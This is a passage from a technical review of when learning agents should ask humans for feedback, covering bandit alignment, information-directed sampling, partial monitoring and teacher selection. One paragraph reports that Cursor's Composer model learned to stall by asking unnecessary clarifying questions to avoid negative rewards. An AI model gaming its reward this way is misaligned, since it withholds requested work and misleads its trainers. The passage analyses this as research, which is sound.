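The opposite policy is explore-then-exploit. For the first τ rounds, Jeon and Van Roy's version takes the most informative action, which is always the one it has tried least often. With 16 arms, it cycles through all 32 actions and asks in half of these rounds. After round τ, it plays the arm with the highest expected reward and never asks again.

They prove that its regret grows at least linearly with T and at least linearly with the number of actions. It grows with T because, as in an ordinary bandit problem, the agent may commit to the wrong arm permanently. It grows with the number of actions because the agent explores all actions equally, including those that already look hopeless.

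They also ran simulations with 16 arms and averaged the results over ten random problems. The agent explored for either 3,200 or 16,000 rounds, trying every action 100 or 500 times. In both cases, regret grew linearly during exploration and more slowly afterwards. It then returned to linear growth because the agent had still not found the best arm in some problems.

The losses in the two phases differ greatly, however. While exploring, the agent loses about 1.05 per round on average, since it loses 1.8 in half the rounds and 0.3 in the other half, so its loss over the shorter exploration phase is about 3,400. If it then settles on an arm that is 0.01 worse than the best, it takes some 340,000 rounds to lose as much again. Over a moderate horizon, most of the loss comes from how the agent explores. Before the first question all arms have the same expected reward, so the agent could compare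 their outcomes at no extra loss and save its questions for arms whose outcomes are predictable. An arm with φ near 1/2 isn't worth a question. Krueger and colleagues similarly find that when agents can learn how the world works without penalty and are penalized only for learning about rewards, it can be best to study the world first to choose better questions.

The theorem also assumes that the stopping time stays the same as the horizon grows. An agent that knows the horizon T can explore for longer when T is larger. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), a survey, explains the standard method of exploring until the chance of picking the wrong arm is at most 1/T. A wrong pick loses at most 1 per round for at most T rounds, so the expected loss from wrong picks is at most 1 in total.

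In ordinary bandit problems, exploring in a separate phase about doubles the regret when the length of that phase depends on T and on the results so far. *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) shows this for two arms with normally distributed rewards and an unknown gap Δ between their means. The best two-phase strategy has regret of about 4 ln T/Δ, and the best strategy of any kind has about 2 ln T/Δ. For a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, these come to roughly 550 and 280.

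The case for stopping is stronger when observations cost money. Krueger and colleagues argue that if an agent declines to pay in one round, it enters the next with the same information and less time to use it, so it has even less reason to pay. The best plan is then to pay for a while and stop for good. *The Price of Knowledge* (Schur, Lago and Fiez, 2026) proves that a two-phase policy of this kind can do as well as any other in such problems, even when the price depends on the action. *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues, 2023) shows that if each observation costs c, every method has worst-case regret of at least order $c^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, and that a method that doesn't adapt to its results can match this.

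These results don't transfer exactly, because an agent in the bandit alignment problem keeps seeing outcomes after it stops asking questions. It might learn that an arm is much more predictable than it thought, which would make another question about that arm worthwhile. But two phases are still enough for sublinear regret, as a simple calculation shows. After n tries of every action, the agent's estimates are off by about 1/√n. It chooses the wrong arm mainly when the two best arms are closer together than that, which has a probability of about 1/√n under the uniform priors, and it then loses about 1/√n per round. The average loss is therefore about 1/n per round. If n is about √T, exploration adds regret on the order of √T, and later mistakes add about T/√T = √T. For a given number of arms, Jeon and Van Roy conjecture the same rate for their preferred method, information-directed sampling.

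The agent needs to know T, but Jeon and Van Roy define its goal as average reward over an endless run. A standard way around this is the "doubling trick", which Besson and Kaufmann (2018) examine in detail in *What Doubling Tricks Can and Can't Do for Multi-Armed Bandits*. The agent plans for 1,000 rounds, then for the next 2,000, then for 4,000, and explores afresh at the start of each stretch. Ten stretches cover just over a million rounds. Jeon and Van Roy reject periodically repeating explore-then-exploit as highly suboptimal, which is right for periods of fixed length but not for periods that keep growing.

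### The comparison with deployed training

Jeon and Van Roy describe the way companies train language models as explore-then-exploit. A company collects human judgements during post-training, without explicitly accounting for their cost, and then deploys the model, which acts on what it learned and does not explore further. They argue that over a long deployment, the model will almost surely encounter dangerous cases that post-training missed.

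That describes a single model with frozen weights fairly well, but companies also keep training models after release. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, described how it retrains its Composer model on real users' interactions and produces a new checkpoint every five hours. The company prefers real users to simulated ones because people are much harder to simulate than computers. Composer is closer to an agent that learns continually from people, and its feedback comes mostly from what users do anyway rather than from questions that interrupt them.

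Composer's training also shows what can happen when the penalty for asking a question is wrong. According to a summary of Cursor's post on daily.dev, the model learned to put off edits by asking unnecessary clarifying questions, because this let it avoid negative rewards. Thompson sampling in the bandit alignment problem has the opposite fault of never asking anything. Including the user's wasted time in Composer's reward would have made stalling less rewarding, which supports Jeon and Van Roy's wider argument that the objective should include a penalty for asking.

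The comparison is weaker in other respects. In the model, every bad action during exploration does real harm and counts towards regret. A company that shows draft answers to paid raters mostly pays for the raters' time, since nobody acts on the bad drafts. The model also treats the arms as independent, whereas in language a judgement about one answer usually provides information about thousands of similar ones. The theorem about τ doesn't measure the danger of missed cases, though that danger is real. The theorem concerns an agent that settles on a slightly inferior arm among 16 it has tried many times, while a missed case is a situation the agent never tried.

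### What carries over to a superintelligent agent

Two features of the model matter more as agents become more capable. First, a system that makes billions of decisions has a very long horizon, so even a small loss per decision adds up, and the benefit of a costly question can far exceed its cost. Second, the agent never finishes learning about its world. Jeon and Van Roy stress that φ and θ are continuous, so identifying them exactly would take infinite information, while each yes-or-no observation provides at most one bit. The agent only needs to know which arm is best, which for 16 arms is at most four bits of information. It can't stop learning with certainty that it has found the best arm, because two arms may be arbitrarily close in value, but for the same reason the losses from its remaining mistakes become very small.

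The rewards represent catastrophic risk poorly. No arm gives a reward below 0 and every question gives −1, so in any single round even the worst action is better for the human than a question. No action is irreversible either, since the arms stay the same after a bad choice. A model of dangerous actions would need some with rewards far below −1.

The results also require θ to stay fixed. If people's preferences changed, old answers would gradually become less useful, and an agent that stopped asking would lose track of what people want. Asking at a fixed rate for ever counts as a failure in this model, but it might be sensible in that case.

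Finally, the answers are noisy but honest. The human says "1" about an arm with the same probability θ that sets the arm's reward, so an agent that asks often enough will learn θ. If the human instead said "1" with probability 1 − θ, an arm that seemed to be worth 0.8 would really be worth 0.2. Asking more questions would then make the agent more confident that the worst of the 16 arms was the best.

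## Information-directed sampling: how often to ask

With information-directed sampling (IDS), which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2014, the agent weighs what it expects to lose in each round against what it expects to learn. IDS avoids the faults of Thompson sampling, which never asks the human anything, and of a fixed schedule, which keeps the agent asking after it no longer needs the answers.

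### The information ratio

Suppose the agent draws its next action at random from some mix π of the available actions. Write Δ(π) for the regret it expects in that round and g(π) for the information it expects to gain. The information ratio of the mix is

$$\Gamma(\pi) = \frac{\Delta(\pi)^2}{g(\pi)}.$$

In each round, IDS recomputes and uses the mix of actions with the smallest ratio. This mix can include an action that is certainly not the best, if the action is informative enough. Because the formula squares the regret, a mix that halves the expected regret is preferable even if it provides only a third of the information. Russo and Van Roy prove that some mix of at most two actions always achieves the minimum, so the agent only has to search pairs of actions.

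For example, an agent has two arms and knows what outcome each produces. It knows that the human values arm 1's outcome at 0.6, but has only a uniform prior over θ, the value of arm 2's outcome. Playing either arm teaches it nothing about θ. It can ask the human about arm 2. Asking earns a reward of −1, and the human answers "1" with probability θ and "0" otherwise.

If the answer is "1", the agent's estimate of θ becomes 2/3 and it switches to arm 2. If the answer is "0", the estimate becomes 1/3 and it stays with arm 1. One question raises the expected reward from 0.6 to ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.633, a gain of 1/30 per round. Asking loses the agent 0.6 in forgone reward and another 1 for the question, a total of 1.6, which it recovers after 48 rounds.

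IDS reaches its decision differently, without counting the rounds that remain. Someone who knew θ would play arm 1 in the 60 per cent of cases where θ is below 0.6, and otherwise arm 2, which is then worth 0.8 on average. That comes to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68. Playing arm 1 thus has an expected regret of 0.08, and asking has one of 1.68. If the agent asks with probability p and an answer provides an amount of information g, the ratio is

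$$\frac{(0.08 + 1.6p)^2}{p\,g},$$

which is smallest at p = 0.08/1.6, or 5 per cent. In general, when only questions are informative, the probability of asking is the expected shortfall from acting now divided by the extra cost of a question (or 1, if the shortfall is larger).

At 5 per cent, the agent asks about once in 20 rounds. Over 20 rounds it expects to lose 20 × 0.08 = 1.6 by not knowing θ, the same amount it loses by asking one question. The rule keeps these two losses equal. As answers come in, the shortfall shrinks and the agent asks less often.

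| Answers so far | Best arm to play now | Expected shortfall | Extra cost of a question | Probability of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Arm 1, worth 0.6 | 0.08 | 1.6 | 5% |
| One "0" | Arm 1, worth 0.6 | 0.021 | 1.6 | 1.3% |
| One "1" | Arm 2, worth 0.67 | 0.072 | 1.67 | 4.3% |
| Three "1"s | Arm 2, worth 0.8 | 0.016 | 1.8 | 0.9% |
| Ten "1"s | Arm 2, worth 0.92 | 0.0002 | 1.92 | 0.01% |

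The randomness is essential. A deterministic rule that always chooses the same action for the same beliefs will play arm 1 forever if it starts there, because playing arm 1 doesn't change the beliefs. Russo and Van Roy use a similar example to show that no such rule can guarantee sublinear regret.

IDS also gives weight to answers that are useful only in combination. If arm 1 were worth 0.7, a single "1" would raise the estimate for arm 2 to 2/3, too low to change the agent's choice, but a second "1" would change it. An agent that valued answers one at a time would never ask. Under IDS, the agent asks with a probability of 2.6 per cent, because the expected shortfall is still 0.045.

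IDS ignores the horizon, so it can ask too often when the horizon is short. With 30 rounds left, the agent would do better not to ask at all, but IDS still starts by asking with a probability of 5 per cent. Russo and Van Roy designed it for long horizons, where the best policy for given beliefs hardly changes from one round to the next.

### Information about what?

Russo and Van Roy count only information about which action is best, while Jeon and Van Roy count all information about θ and φ. In the example above, the agent asks 5 per cent of the time under both versions because g drops out of the calculation, but the versions can differ when the agent has several questions to choose from.

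Russo and Van Roy had warned against the broader measure. They describe a shop that can show a customer any selection of n products and is rewarded by the customer's satisfaction with the one they choose. Showing everything is always best, so the shop has nothing to learn. But an agent that gets a bonus for information about the customer's full ranking will, after seeing the customer's favourite, hide it to discover the second favourite, then hide that one too, and so on.

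A milder form of this problem occurs in bandit alignment. Every question there carries the same penalty, so replacing a question in the mix with a more informative one always improves the mix. By Jeon and Van Roy's measure, the most informative question is roughly the one the agent has asked least often. Their version of IDS therefore spreads its questions almost evenly over the arms. It keeps asking even about an arm whose outcome is a coin toss, where no answer is useful. Expected reward affects how often the agent asks and which arms it plays, but barely affects what it asks. The original measure would direct questions to the arms where an answer could change the choice. With 16 arms the waste is tolerable, but an agent that could ask a person about millions of things, few of them relevant to any decision, would need the original measure.

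### The regret bound

Information ratios are useful in proofs because they limit the regret of any method. By definition, the expected regret in a round is the square root of the ratio times the information gained. Adding up the rounds with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Jeon and Van Roy obtain

$$R(T) \le \sqrt{\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}[\Gamma_t]}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{I(\theta,\phi;H_T)},$$

where $H_T$ is everything the agent has seen by round T and I is the information it provides about θ and φ. An agent can have high regret only if it pays a lot for each bit or gathers a great many bits.

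They show that the second factor, the total information, is at most |A| ln(4T), where |A| counts both arms and questions. It grows only logarithmically with T because repeated observations of the same thing become less informative. For 16 arms and a million rounds, the limit is about 700 bits, while identifying the best arm takes at most 4 bits.

The first factor is harder, because no simple formula describes the mix that IDS chooses. Jeon and Van Roy instead analyse a simpler rule. It picks an arm by Thompson sampling and then, with a small probability ε, asks about that arm instead of playing it. IDS minimises the ratio, so its ratio can't exceed that of the simpler rule. If ε is small, the rule learns slowly about θ, which contributes up to |A|T/ε to the sum of the ratios. If ε is large, it spends too much on questions, which contributes up to 32ε²T². Setting ε to √(|A|/T) limits the sum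 to $33\sqrt{|A|T^3}$, and putting both factors together gives the main theorem:

$$R(T) \le \sqrt{33\ln(4T)}\;|A|^{3/4}\,T^{3/4}.$$

This bound is sublinear in both the horizon and the number of actions, but numerically very weak. For 16 arms and a million rounds, it allows a regret of 9.5 million, while an agent that only asked questions would lose 1.8 million. The bound drops below the loss from picking arms at random only after about 4 trillion rounds.

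Some of this weakness comes from the choice of ε. With $\varepsilon = \tfrac14(|A|/T)^{1/3}$, the same two contributions add up to $6|A|^{2/3}T^{4/3}$, and the regret is then at most

$$\sqrt{6\ln(4T)}\;|A|^{5/6}\,T^{2/3}.$$

This grows more slowly with T and beats random play after about 300 million rounds.

Jeon and Van Roy conjecture that the true rate is much lower, about √(|A|T), as in an ordinary bandit problem. Their evidence is the simulation on ten random 16-arm problems in which the regret of explore-then-exploit returned to linear growth. On a log-log plot, the slope of IDS's regret approached 1/2, as it would if regret grew like √T.

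Ten problems is a small sample, because long-run regret depends heavily on how close the two best arms are, and one close pair can dominate the average. The comparison also favors IDS, because neither explore-then-exploit agent had a stopping time tuned to the horizon.

### Partial monitoring

Partial monitoring, a theory older than the alignment literature, covers problems in which feedback need not reveal the reward. Aldo Rustichini introduced it in 1999. Its main result sorts problems with finitely many actions into four classes by how fast regret must grow in the worst case. *Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2020) credits the full classification to a series of papers by Gábor Bartók and others, including a major one from 2014.

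| Class | What the agent can find out | Worst-case regret | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | It has nothing to find out | 0 | One action is best whatever the facts |
| Easy | Actions that may be the best reveal how they compare | About √T | Slot machines |
| Hard | Only actions known to be inferior reveal it | About $T^{2/3}$ | Questions with a price |
| Hopeless | No action reveals it | Proportional to T | The two painkillers, if the agent can't ask the patient |

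The easy and hard classes differ in how much it costs to tell two similar arms apart. Suppose a question costs 1, the horizon is a million rounds, and two arms differ in value by 0.01. The agent needs about 1/0.01² = 10,000 answers to find the better one, which cost 10,000. If it doesn't ask and picks the wrong arm, it loses 0.01 a million times, which is also 10,000. With slot machines, each try of the worse arm would cost only 0.01, so the same evidence would cost about 100. Tucker and colleagues base their lower bound on this situation. For a price c and horizon T, the hardest gap is about $(c/T)^{1/3}$.

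Kirschner and colleagues show that one version of IDS achieves the best possible growth rate of regret in every class of problem, up to logarithmic factors, without tuning. Earlier methods for the same problems relied on forced exploration and achieved only $T^{2/3}$, even on easy ones. The result holds for every possible θ, while Jeon and Van Roy's theorem holds on average over the prior. The proof uses the fact that the IDS mix has at most twice the estimated regret of the best single action. The mix in the worked example reaches this limit, with an estimated regret of 0.16 against 0.08.

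The theorem requires both rewards and observations to be linear in the unknown quantities. If the agent knows φ, the bandit alignment problem meets this condition, because the mean reward of arm i is $(1-\phi_i) + (2\phi_i-1)\theta_i$. If the agent must also learn φ, the mean reward contains a product of two unknowns and the theorem no longer applies. A longer treatment of the framework, *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023), leaves extending IDS beyond linear problems to future work.

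### Worst cases and averages

A worst-case rate of $T^{2/3}$ is compatible with a conjectured rate of √T, because the conjecture is about an average over a uniform prior. A heuristic calculation for only the two best arms, without constants and logarithms, shows how large the difference can be.

Suppose the agent asks n questions at price c each. In the worst case, the arms differ by about 1/√n, which is too little for the agent to tell them apart, so it may lose T/√n over the remaining rounds. The total, cn + T/√n, is smallest when n is about $(T/c)^{2/3}$, which gives the hard rate. But under a uniform prior such close pairs are rare, and the later loss averages only about T/n, as in the earlier calculation for explore-then-exploit. The total is then cn + T/n, which is smallest when n is √(T/c) and equals 2√(cT) at that point. For a price of 1 and a million rounds, the agent asks 1,000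 questions and has a total loss of about 2,000, compared with 10,000 questions and a total loss of about 20,000 in the worst case.

IDS is useful because it doesn't need to know T and can ask fewer questions when the answers are clear. The conjectured rate alone is no reason to prefer it, since explore-then-exploit can match that rate with a stopping time tuned to T.

Asking fewer questions in clear cases could greatly reduce the average regret. If the arms differ by δ, about 1/δ² answers are enough to tell them apart, and the agent should give up on doing so only when δ is below about $(c/T)^{1/3}$. Averaged over all gaps, this rough reasoning gives regret of order $c^{2/3}T^{1/3}$, or a few hundred instead of 2,000. Schur and colleagues prove a related result for paid observations. For a fixed set of arms, the best possible regret grows only like log T times a sum in which an arm with gap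 Δ contributes (Δ + c)/Δ². At a price of 1, an arm contributes 110 if its gap is 0.1 and 10,100 if its gap is 0.01. So √T may not be the best average rate in the bandit alignment problem either. Jeon and Van Roy leave the question of lower bounds open.

### Paying to see rewards

Some studies of agents that must pay to observe a reward deal with complications that the bandit alignment problem leaves out, such as decisions that may change the agent's situation. Krueger and colleagues point out that an agent in such a world shouldn't pay to evaluate a situation it can't avoid. For example, every game of chess starts from the same position, so learning how good that position is can't improve any move. Krueger and colleagues also tested rules that estimate the value of knowing each reward and ask more often where that value is high.

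In *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Schulze and Evans (2018) treated the whole problem as planning under uncertainty and searched through possible futures, including future answers. This accounts for everything IDS ignores, such as the number of rounds left, but it takes a lot of computation. According to Tucker and colleagues, the tests on bandits ran for at most 40 rounds.

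Tucker and colleagues use a rule that takes less computation. The agent maintains an upper bound on its future regret and asks whenever an answer would lower that bound by more than the question costs. In simulations, Krueger and colleagues' rule stopped asking earlier but picked the wrong arm more often, which did little harm over short horizons but more over long ones. Tucker and colleagues also tested their rule on records of which articles visitors read on Yahoo's front page. It did as well as a model fitted to all the data in advance, even though each observation had a cost.

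Prices can also differ between questions. A person can check a short factual answer in seconds, while an expert may need hours to check a long proof. Schur and colleagues designed a method for this case that can learn about an expensive option by asking about cheaper ones that resemble it. In one simulation, its regret barely changed as the highest price increased, while regret rose for methods that ignored price differences. IDS can also take prices into account. When only questions are informative, the smallest ratio comes from the question with the lowest extra cost per unit of information.

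In other problems, called monitored Markov decision processes, the agent has to do something before it can see any rewards. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes a world with a small coin nearby, a large coin further away and a button that switches on reward monitoring at a cost. Until the agent presses the button, it can assume that both coins are equally valuable. An optimistic agent therefore collects the small one, which takes fewer steps, and never learns that the large one is worth more. IDS as described here plans only one round ahead, so it would assign no value to walking towards a distant button.

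Some rewards may stay hidden whatever the agent does. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) gives the case where the agent can never observe any reward as an example of a hopeless problem. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) considers worlds where only some rewards are unobservable, and studies the best performance the agent can guarantee whatever those rewards are. The reward for an outcome too complicated for any human to evaluate would be unobservable in this sense. IDS cannot reveal it, because IDS can only choose among questions that somebody can answer.

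### From sixteen arms to neural networks

IDS requires calculating the expected regret and expected information gain of every action. Russo and Van Roy write that there is no efficient general method for this, because both quantities involve integrals over all the unknowns at once. The agent in the 16-arm simulation only tracks 32 beta distributions, which it can update by counting, but that method doesn't work for a neural network with billions of parameters.

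Jeon and Van Roy suggest approximating IDS at that scale with epinets, small networks attached to a large one to represent its uncertainty. They didn't test this, so their paper provides no evidence about how the rule behaves when the agent misjudges its own uncertainty. The agent asks at a rate proportional to the shortfall it expects. If it underestimated the shortfall by a factor of ten, it would ask a tenth as often as it should and miss answers that could have corrected its estimate.

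### If the price is wrong

The designers also have to put a price on the human's time, and they may get it wrong. In the two-arm example the right price is 1, and the agent starts by asking 5 per cent of the time, so it waits about 20 rounds for its first answer. If the designers set the price at 0.1, the extra cost of a question appears to be 0.7 and the agent asks 11 per cent of the time. If they set it at 10, the agent asks less than 1 per cent of the time and waits about 130 rounds for its first answer.

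Moderate errors in the price the agent assigns to a question do limited damage. In the heuristic calculation for the average case, an agent whose price is four times too high or too low loses 25 per cent more than it would with the correct price, and one that is wrong by a factor of 100 loses about five times as much. In each case the loss still grows as √T. It grows linearly if the designers make a question more rewarding than the best arm, for instance by counting every exchange with the user as a success, because the agent then rates asking as its best action and never stops.

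Setting the price too high is as bad as setting it too low here only because every arm is worth between 0 and 1. If some actions could do great harm, acting without an answer would be much worse than asking too often, so it would be safer to set the price too low.

The model takes the cost of a question as given, but how much a person minds being interrupted is itself a preference. It varies between people and from hour to hour, so it arguably belongs in θ with everything else the agent has to learn. Krueger and colleagues suggest letting the human set the cost as the work goes on. The agent would then know the current cost of a question, provided the human can judge it better than the designers could.

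## Hidden-utility bandits: choosing whom to ask

So far, the agent has had only one person to ask. Most systems that learn from people have many, and some of those people know more than others or charge more for their time. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) introduced the hidden-utility bandit for this situation. Jeon and Van Roy later built their model on it.

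### Fruit and conference papers

Each arm of a hidden-utility bandit produces items at random, with probabilities that the agent has to learn. Each item has a utility, which the agent receives but never sees. Instead of pulling an arm, the agent can pay a "teacher" to compare two items. Teachers differ in price and reliability, but they all assign the same utilities to items.

In the simplest example, the agent pulls one arm and gets an apple, worth 8, then pulls another and gets a banana, worth 2. It doesn't know either value, so it gives up a turn to ask an expert which fruit is better. The expert says apples, and the agent pulls the first arm from then on. Unlike an answer in Jeon and Van Roy's simple case, the expert's answer helps with every arm that produces apples or bananas.

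In the second example, a system recommends AI conferences to a PhD student. The arms are conferences and the items are types of paper. An application paper is worth 8 to this student, a benchmark paper 5 and a theory paper 1. The last column of the table shows what would change if application papers were worth 6.

| Conference | Application | Benchmark | Theory | Average value | Average if application papers are worth 6 |
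|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 80% | 0% | 20% | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| ICML | 20% | 80% | 0% | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| AAAI | 20% | 20% | 60% | 3.2 | 2.8 |

The student ranks the three types of paper in the same order either way, but the best conference changes from ICLR to ICML. The system therefore has to estimate how much better application papers are, but professors can only tell it which of two types is better.

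### The Boltzmann model of error

Freedman and colleagues assume that teachers are Boltzmann-rational. A teacher with reliability β prefers item i to item j with probability

$$P = \frac{e^{\beta U(i)}}{e^{\beta U(i)} + e^{\beta U(j)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(U(i) - U(j))}}.$$

A larger β here means a more reliable teacher, the reverse of the notation in *The Off-Switch Game*. At β = 0 the teacher guesses at random, and as β grows the error rate falls towards zero. Errors are also rarer when the gap in utility is wider. A teacher with β = 0.5 picks the apple over the banana 95 per cent of the time, but would do so only 62 per cent of the time if the banana were worth 7.

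So the error rate indicates the size of the gap. If a teacher with β = 1 prefers one item 88 times out of 100, the gap is about 2. A perfectly reliable teacher would prefer the better item every time, whether the gap was 1 or 3. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) had used this to explain why an agent can learn more from a less rational teacher.

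The standard measure of how precisely an answer pins down the gap is its Fisher information, which for a single pair of items is β²P(1 − P). Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a version of it for many pairs at once. The factor P(1 − P) is largest when the answer is hard to predict, and β² reflects how strongly the answer depends on the gap. After n answers, the estimate of the gap is typically off by one over the square root of n times the information per answer. For a gap of 2:

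| Reliability β | Picks the better item | Information per answer | Answers needed for a typical error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 0.000025 | 160,000 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.0025 | 1,600 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.105 | 38 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.022 | 180 |
| 50 | Practically always | Practically 0 | More than anyone could give |

On this measure, the most informative teacher gets the comparison right about 92 per cent of the time, whatever the gap. For a gap of 2, that teacher has a β of 1.2.

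The measure applies once the agent has a rough idea of the gap. Before that, it mainly needs to learn which item is better, and a reliable teacher is the best person to ask. Barnett and colleagues simulated restaurant recommendations with 21 teachers whose β ranged from 0 to 4. Their agent always chose the teacher whose next answer would reduce its expected error the most. Over 100 questions, it learned the reward more accurately than an agent that always asked the most reliable teacher. It began with reliable teachers and moved to less reliable ones as it became more certain of the order.

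*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) proves that in some problems a perfectly rational person behaves the same way whatever they value, while a Boltzmann-rational person's choice probabilities identify their values completely.

The advantage of unreliable teachers depends partly on what the agent can ask. Errors are useful here because the agent can only ask about single items. If it could ask about mixtures of papers, a perfectly reliable professor could settle the student's problem in one answer, by saying whether 80 per cent application and 20 per cent theory is better than 20 per cent application and 80 per cent benchmark.

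It also depends on the formula being right. Suppose a teacher presses the wrong button 12 per cent of the time, however easy the question. An agent that assumes β = 1 will conclude that every pair of items differs by 2. Chan and colleagues found in simulations that treating a systematic bias, such as short-sightedness, as random Boltzmann noise could leave the agent worse off than if it had kept its prior.

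### Planning whom to ask

Active teacher selection (ATS) is Freedman and colleagues' method for the hidden-utility bandit. It treats the task as a POMDP whose hidden state consists of the items' utilities and the arms' probabilities. This state never changes, so the agent's actions affect only what it knows and what it earns.

The agent keeps a belief over the possible states and updates it by Bayes' rule after every item or answer. To choose an action, it simulates many possible futures from its current belief, each a sequence of pulls, questions and results, and arranges them in a search tree. At the end of each branch, it estimates the remaining value by assuming that it will keep pulling whichever arm looks best at that point. It then takes the action whose simulated futures have the highest average value.

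The agent chooses the teacher but not the question, because the model picks the two items at random. Liu and colleagues' method chooses both. In their main simulation with 1,000 answers, the average error in the learned reward was 3.30 when both were random, 2.16 when the method chose only the teacher, 1.48 when it chose only the question, and 1.25 when it chose both.

### The conference experiment

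Freedman and colleagues tested ATS on 20 versions of the conference problem, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps on each. The three professors had β values of 0, 0.01 and 50, and asking one used up a turn but had no other penalty. The main baselines were explore-then-exploit agents that spent the first 50, 100 or 200 steps choosing at random between pulling an arm and asking a professor.

ATS earned the most discounted reward and learned the most accurate utilities. It chose the best conference about as often as the baselines that explored for 100 or 200 steps, but it asked fewer questions at the start. Discounting gives early steps more weight, so asking questions then gives up more reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first 200 steps carry 87 per cent of the total weight, and the longest-exploring baseline used about half of them to ask questions.

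The baselines were also handicapped, regardless of their timing, because they learned only from the professor with β = 0.01. That professor prefers an application paper to a theory paper only 51.7 per cent of the time, even though the application paper's utility is 7 higher. An agent that explores for 200 steps gets about 33 answers on each pair of paper types, so the share of answers favouring one type is typically off by about 9 percentage points. This produces an error of about 35 in the estimated utility gap, far more than any real difference between the papers. A baseline that asked the reliable professor would have been a better test of when to ask, though it would have needed another way to estimate utilities, because the baselines' formula gives an infinite gap when a professor's answers never vary.

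In a separate comparison, one version of ATS chose when to ask but got a random professor each time. It pulled all three arms about equally often and usually failed to identify the best one, while the version that chose its professor did much better. This is the paper's clearest evidence that the choice of teacher matters, but the difference between the professors was extreme. Few real annotators always guess or never err.

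The experiment doesn't show that unreliable teachers are useful, although Freedman and colleagues note that the system will sometimes learn more from the second professor than from the third. The system would need about 40,000 answers from the second professor to tell whether application papers are worth 8 or 6 by comparing them with benchmark papers, and to be right five times in six. It would need only nine from a professor with β = 1. ATS had only 1,000 steps, so it must have gained mainly by asking the reliable professor about the order.

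### A vaccine trial

Freedman and colleagues also applied the model to a simulated trial of COVID-19 vaccines. The arms are Vaccine A, Vaccine B and no vaccine, and the items are a patient's symptoms: none (a utility of 8), a cough (3) or a fever (0.5). The average utility is 7.5 for Vaccine A, 5.75 for Vaccine B and 5 for no vaccine. The teachers are a symptom survey, an antigen test and a PCR test, with β values of 0.36, 1.32 and 2.54. Their estimated costs are $1.20, $42 and $62, which convert to 0.006, 0.21 and 0.31 units of utility.

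ATS and the explore-then-exploit agents all found the best vaccine, but ATS used far fewer tests. A baseline that picked arms at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more reward than ATS, but it never learned which vaccine was best. Freedman and colleagues suggest that it did well because it avoided the cost of testing. Testing reduces reward mainly by using up a step in which the agent could have pulled an arm. A PCR test costs 0.31, but a random arm would have earned about 6.1 in the same step.

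So the agent that learned nothing did better by the model's measure. Freedman and colleagues prefer ATS because a trial should also identify the best vaccine, but the reward doesn't include that goal. Knowing the best vaccine mainly helps patients treated after the trial, and the model doesn't include them. A designer who wants an agent to gather information for later use has to include that use in the reward or extend the horizon to cover it.

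The tests in the simulation may also be unrealistically accurate. With the stated utilities, the formula implies that an antigen test confuses a patient without symptoms with one who has a fever only once in 20,000 comparisons.

### Small problems and missing guarantees

ATS needs a small set of possible utilities. If each item can have ten values, three items give 1,000 combinations and 30 items give $10^{30}$, not counting the possibilities for what the arms produce. It helps that the search uses a sample of possible states rather than all of them, but Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that a neural-network reward model would need a different way to represent uncertainty.

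The theory guarantees that ATS approaches the best possible action for its current belief as the number of simulated futures grows, but it doesn't bound how much the agent loses with a fixed amount of computation. Freedman and colleagues also give an upper bound on the number of questions needed to learn the utilities, but that bound gets smaller as the required confidence increases, so it can't be correct as stated.

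Liu and colleagues give a bound for a related problem. With a budget of T answers, the resulting policy's shortfall shrinks roughly like 1/√T once T is large enough. Their agent finishes learning before it acts, so the bound doesn't cover when to stop asking.

### Finding out who is reliable

In the main model, the agent knows every teacher's β. Freedman and colleagues show how to estimate it from how often each teacher prefers the better of two items, but the answers depend only on β multiplied by the difference in utility between the items. Doubling every β and halving every utility would leave the answer probabilities unchanged, so the agent could still rank the arms but couldn't tell whether a question was worth its cost.

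In a simulation with two teachers, whose true β values were 0.01 and 1, the estimates had a mean squared error of 0.061, which Freedman and colleagues call accurate. That is a typical error of about 0.25, which is small relative to the second teacher's β but 25 times the first teacher's.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) reports that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. If a person chooses the worse of two items that differ by 2 in utility, an agent that assumes β = 1 gives that choice a 12 per cent chance and adjusts its beliefs moderately. An agent that assumes β = 50 gives it a chance of about $10^{-43}$, so it practically rules out the truth after a single slip. An agent that underestimates β learns too cautiously. Ghosal and colleagues got good estimates of β by first asking people for feedback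 on tasks where the reward was already known, using only 20 responses for each type of feedback.

A person's reliability also varies by subject. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that many models of teacher selection ignore this. Liu and colleagues give each teacher a separate β for each type of question. They tested their method on real comparisons of chatbot answers, with 14 groups of annotators and 22 topics. The answers their reward model selected averaged a human rating of 69.7, compared with 68.7 when questions and annotators were chosen at random. With larger batches of questions, the gain was only half a point.

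Choosing a teacher helps less when the agent's work is too hard for any teacher to judge. When a teacher's reliability β is small, each answer provides about β²/4 of information, so if every teacher's β is halved, the agent has to ask about four times as many questions. If β is zero for every teacher, the answers provide no information, however many the agent collects.

### One utility function for everyone

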